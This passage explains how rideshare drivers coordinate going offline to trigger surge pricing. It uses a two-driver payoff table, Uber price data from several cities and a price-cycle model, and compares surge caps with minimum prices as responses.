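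| | The other driver stays online | The other driver goes offline |
|---|---|---|
| Stay online | $7.50 | $13.33 |
| Go offline | $6.67 | $15.00 |

A driver gains by going offline only if the other driver does too, which is why drivers at the airport had to coordinate. But with an average of 1.9 passengers, a driver gains whatever the other does. Drivers have less reason to go offline if higher prices deter riders, because a driver who waits may then find no passenger.

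The researchers recorded about 28 million Uber price estimates in May and June 2019 to look for the same behaviour elsewhere. At Reagan airport, evening surges had no apparent relation to the number of arriving air passengers. Prices showed similar repeated spikes in cities including Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago and Chennai. The researchers couldn't see which drivers were online, so deliberate shortages are a likely but unproven explanation for those spikes.

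Drivers may not gain in the long run. *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* (Yu, Ma and Wierman, 2022) models a repeating cycle in which the price falls after drivers come back online, so they go offline again. This can be an equilibrium, in which no driver gains by being the only one to stop. But in areas with enough drivers and riders, the cycle lowers drivers' total earnings. A few receive high fares just after the return, many others receive less than they would have at a steady price, and all spend more time waiting. The two-driver game doesn't include this effect because it ends after one surge.

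On a heat map, a shortage created by drivers switching off their apps looks the same as a real one. Drivers from other districts may therefore head to a zone that already has plenty of cars. A bonus funded by surge payments, as at Lyft, could mislead drivers in the same way.

After the reports from Reagan airport, the response was to limit the maximum surge. Schröder and colleagues doubt that this works and suggest that it can even backfire where riders are very sensitive to price, because a smaller surge drives fewer riders away and so makes it less risky for drivers to go offline. Yu and colleagues instead recommend a minimum price, since drivers go offline when the price has dropped too far. As a rule of thumb, they suggest setting the minimum where twice as many riders would request a trip as at the best steady price.
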